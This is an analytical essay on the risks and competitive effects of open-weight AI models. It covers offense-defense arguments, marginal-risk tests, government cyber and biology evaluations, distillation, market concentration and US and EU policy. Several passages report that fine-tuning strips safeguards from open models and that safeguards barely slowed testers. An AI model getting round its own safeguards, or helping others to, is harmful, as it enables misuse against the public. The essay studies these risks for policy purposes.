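Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked a related question about publishing research. They argue that publication helps defenders most when attackers would probably have found the knowledge anyway and a good defence exists that people can adopt easily. Software flaws often meet all three conditions. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

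Many other weaknesses are harder to repair. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which can be even harder to change. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People recognize one another by voice, and no software update can stop them from doing so. A detector might identify artificial speech, but using one could require monitoring ordinary calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it.

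Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They observe that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. A marketplace for finished services would require less skill, so it could also help less capable attackers and defenders. However, their analysis covers only deliberate misuse and omits other benefits of openness, including greater civilian control, so they do not claim to settle whether researchers should publish.

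### Whether defences can keep up

Software should be one of the easier areas to defend, but even there researchers disagree about how much it helps to search for flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a 2005 argument by Eric Rescorla, who questioned whether finding security holes is worthwhile. He argued that attackers are unlikely to have found any particular flaw that defenders find, so more searching by defenders barely reduces the supply of flaws available to attackers. The most sophisticated study Garfinkel and Dafoe knew of supported the first of these claims, though not conclusively.

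Their own model matches Rescorla's conclusion when both sides search little, because defensive searching then achieves almost nothing. In the system with 100 flaws, the defenders' work cancels only one of the attacker's discoveries if each side finds 10 flaws, but 81 if each side finds 90.

It is hard to tell from public records how far defenders have got, because the records contain only disclosed flaws, while zero days are flaws that defenders do not know about. A rising total could mean that defenders are using up a limited supply, or that programmers are creating new flaws just as quickly. The share of flaws that attackers exploit can also mislead. If it stayed at 1% while recorded flaws doubled from 50,000 to 100,000, attackers would be exploiting 1,000 flaws instead of 500.

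Such figures also would not compare decentralized with centralized AI. A centralized company could use its own model to find flaws and report them to the software's maintainers, who would still have to repair them. This would help defenders without giving everyone the model.

A broader answer to the danger of diffusion is to make society better able to withstand attacks, whoever carries them out. This includes fixing software promptly and changing habits. For example, a company that confirms large payments through a second channel is harder to deceive with an imitation of its chief executive's voice. Bostrom expects that openness about what AI can do would help societies prepare, and developers could share this information without releasing their code.

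This kind of resilience would lower *p* in the formula for every actor, including those no regulator can reach, and it could work even after a dangerous capability has spread. That makes it the best reply to the diffusion argument. But the reply is not specific to decentralization, because a society that depends on five AI companies also needs good defences against them and against anyone who steals their models. Resilience also takes time to build, and it helps least against threats like Bostrom's microorganism, for which there may be no affordable defence. Decentralizers therefore need a reason to think defences will arrive before the most dangerous capabilities spread, or a way to hold those capabilities back until they do.

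## What open-weight models show about the thesis

Companies have given away capable AI models for several years, so open weights offer evidence about what happens when access to AI spreads. But they differ from what Montes and Goertzel proposed, because sellers on SingularityNET keep their models, whereas a developer who releases open weights hands over copies that nobody can take back.

The market works with secret models, and a developer can post weights on an ordinary website without a blockchain. A seller could also download an open-weight model and sell calls to it on the market, if the licence allows. According to TechInformed, the licence for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, lets people use, change and redistribute the model, but some businesses must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling access to it.

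| Who can... | Market such as SingularityNET | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| run the model? | The seller; customers only send requests | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power |
| change it? | The seller | Anyone with a copy and the skill |
| withdraw it? | The seller, at any time | Nobody, once others have copies |
| profit from it? | The seller, who sets the price | The developer and anyone who hosts it or builds on it, within the licence |
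| govern it? | The seller governs the model; token holders and a foundation share power over the market | The developer sets the licence and the original behaviour; each user decides the rest |

Open weights are therefore a harsher test of safety than SingularityNET would be. They are in one way a more favorable test of whether access weakens an oligopoly, because users get the model itself. But they come with no promise of income for small developers, which was half of the 2019 proposal.

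### How much risk a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that critics of open weights should measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A model that explains something already on Wikipedia adds little. Their test has six steps:

1. Name the threat and who would carry it out.
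2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies, each of a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. They also made two preliminary assessments of marginal risk. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, where attackers already had tools and defenders could also use AI. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt an open model to depict a particular person and many such models ran on a phone or laptop.

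The test does not settle whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits and any unforeseen risks. It also compares each release only with the best model already available, so it can miss risk that builds up over several releases. If ten releases in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, each increase looks minor, but together they raise the chance by ten points.

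Seger, Dreksler and colleagues had made the opposing case a few months earlier in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They agreed that openness had done more good than harm so far, and thought the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers. But they expected some future models to be too risky to open, at least at first. Like Shevlane and Dafoe, they thought openness helps defenders less with AI than with ordinary software. Attackers can disable a model's safeguards, and nobody can make users install fixes.

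They preferred staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually, and structured access, in which researchers and auditors use the model through a controlled interface. The developer could still stop either one.

The disagreement is mostly about the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues wanted evidence of added harm, whereas Seger and colleagues wanted a rigorous assessment before model weights were released, because a release cannot be reversed. Seger and Bommasani, a member of Kapoor's group, later worked with Casper, O'Brien and colleagues on *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which set out what research was still missing.

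### Tests of biological and cyber risk

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since 2019. Before the release, its researchers maximized the models' dangerous abilities to estimate the worst that someone could do with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that they gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases because OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene afterwards. The researchers compared gpt-oss with closed models and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies.

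*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Other leading open-weight models did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b after concluding that the release could add some biological capability.

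The comparison may overstate what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give the rival open models the same harmful training. The result also depends on the baseline, since gpt-oss looked ordinary partly because other companies had already released similar models.

Closed models may not be much safer than open-weight ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that the safeguards of large language models did little to stop novices from using them for biological tasks with both helpful and harmful applications. If a closed model's safeguards fail, releasing its weights adds less risk than it would if they worked, although the total risk is higher. The study covered only work on a computer, so it does not show how much the novices could have achieved in a laboratory.

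The evidence on cyberattacks is more detailed. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. One part used 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

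In the other part, each model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. Overall, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. At advertised prices, a long run cost about $85 with the comparable closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

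In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of Kimi K3. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports the results. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The previous best open-weight model had scored 24%. In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times.

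These simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show that the models could break into a well-protected company. But they do make the 2024 assessment of cyber risk look dated. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. The first assumption still partly holds, because defenders can use the best closed models several months before attackers get an open equivalent. AISI describes this lead as time to prepare, but it would shrink if open models caught up.

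Open weights also help defenders directly. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reported that commercial models had refused to analyse material from a live attack, so it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) includes this case and cautions that the measured lag between two releases does not show how long an attacker needs to switch models, or how long an attack or a defence takes to come into use.

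Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that the largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise, so the added risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. Renting access from a hosting company is much cheaper, but the host can watch for abuse. Tse and colleagues leave out the danger of an AI escaping human control because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The safety organization Concordia AI produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2 and has a commercial interest in how people judge open weights.

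### How long safeguards last

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the separate filters that a company would put around it. The only remaining protection is what developers can build into the weights. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any such protection, so developers can only make it harder to remove. Casper and colleagues also report that people have already modified thousands of open-weight language models to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues note that even well-meant changes can weaken safeguards.

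Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising, because a model cannot easily reveal what it never learned. In experiments, this filtering has substantially reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. In one case it used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another attempt, with gpt-oss, was ineffective. Casper and colleagues think that filtering works best for whole fields of science and less well for narrow topics or for habits such as refusing harmful requests. They consider it an open question whether filtering would work for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

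Hosting sites can still take a model down after its release, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a significant barrier to many casual misusers. Removal does not stop people who already have a copy or know where to find one.

### How far open models trail

In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) expected the gap between industry's private models and those open to the community to stay large or grow. Five years later, the gap is a matter of months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight model's score on a general index and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached that score.

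On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when its weights came out.

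Raschka's figures do not show open-weight models steadily catching up. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. The figures also exclude models that companies have not released, so the true gap is probably larger.

Other measurements give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found that the lag on its own general index has averaged four months since January 2026. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, although the same model had been five months behind on AISI's shorter cyber tasks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores behind that ranking come from only a few tests. They also report that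 open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

The 2021 forecast overestimated the size of the gap but was right that it would last. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. The forecast also contrasted industry with the community, but the models that narrowed the gap came from industry too. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Meta and Amazon publish weights voluntarily and could stop doing so.

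### The dispute over distillation

Some of the catching up may depend on the closed models, because developers can train a model on a stronger model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), published by AsiaOne, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industry.

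In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B. Others could then reuse the American model's expensive answers as training data at no further cost.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and each side has a reason to prefer its own account. The documents show that distillation is widespread, but not how much of any model's ability comes from it. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, although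 OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors.

The Decoder took Kimi K3's weak cyber results as support for the allegations against Moonshot. That is a thin argument, because a model can be worse at hacking than at other work for many reasons. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that borrowing also goes the other way, and that prominent American developers had built products on Chinese open models.

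The answer matters for Montes and Goertzel's argument because, if distillation explains most of the progress, open models depend on the oligopoly they are supposed to weaken. Closed companies could then widen the gap by guarding their outputs better. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026), the White House's science office promised in April 2026 to help those companies detect unauthorized extraction. If engineering explains most of the progress, open models are real competitors that would survive such measures.

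### Whether openness has reduced concentration

Open weights have widened the choice of models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter by volume of text had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. That month DeepSeek overtook Google, which had received the most requests for 51 weeks. The data leaves out everyone who buys directly from a large AI company, and Mozilla advocates open models.

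Open models are still harder to use than to download. Mozilla's survey found that developers put open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and their most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure. The releases also don't let outsiders rebuild the models. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla checked included the training data information required by the usual definition of open-source AI.

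This fits a prediction by Kapoor and colleagues that open models would increase competition among businesses that build on them but not among suppliers of chips and computing power. Open models therefore partly address Montes and Goertzel's complaint about businesses that cannot afford their own AI, and they do so without a token or a ledger. The power to produce the best models is still concentrated. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average.

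Training over the internet could spread that power, because many people would contribute their own machines. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model that participants trained through Bittensor, described it in 2026 as the largest run of this kind. It has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

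6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, about 80 times as many as Covenant-72B used, and the largest companies' training runs have grown since then. Covenant-72B shows that strangers can train a large model together without one company owning the machines, though they cannot yet train one that competes with frontier models.

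### Policy on open weights

The US government has mostly favoured open weights. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, encourages them and lets developers decide whether to release a model. The voluntary testing framework of August 2026 covers only closed models and explicitly does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. If Chan is right, the administration shares part of Montes and Goertzel's diagnosis.

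That policy may change. Semafor reported in *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) that a senior official had left room in July for further action on open models because of concerns about China. Mitchell wrote in *SCOOP* (2026) that officials had told AI companies they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

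Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act exempts developers of open models from some documentation duties if the licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model and the developer publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 405B is above that threshold and Covenant-72B is far below it.

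Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a developer withdraw or recall a model. A developer that had already published the weights could only stop distributing new copies.
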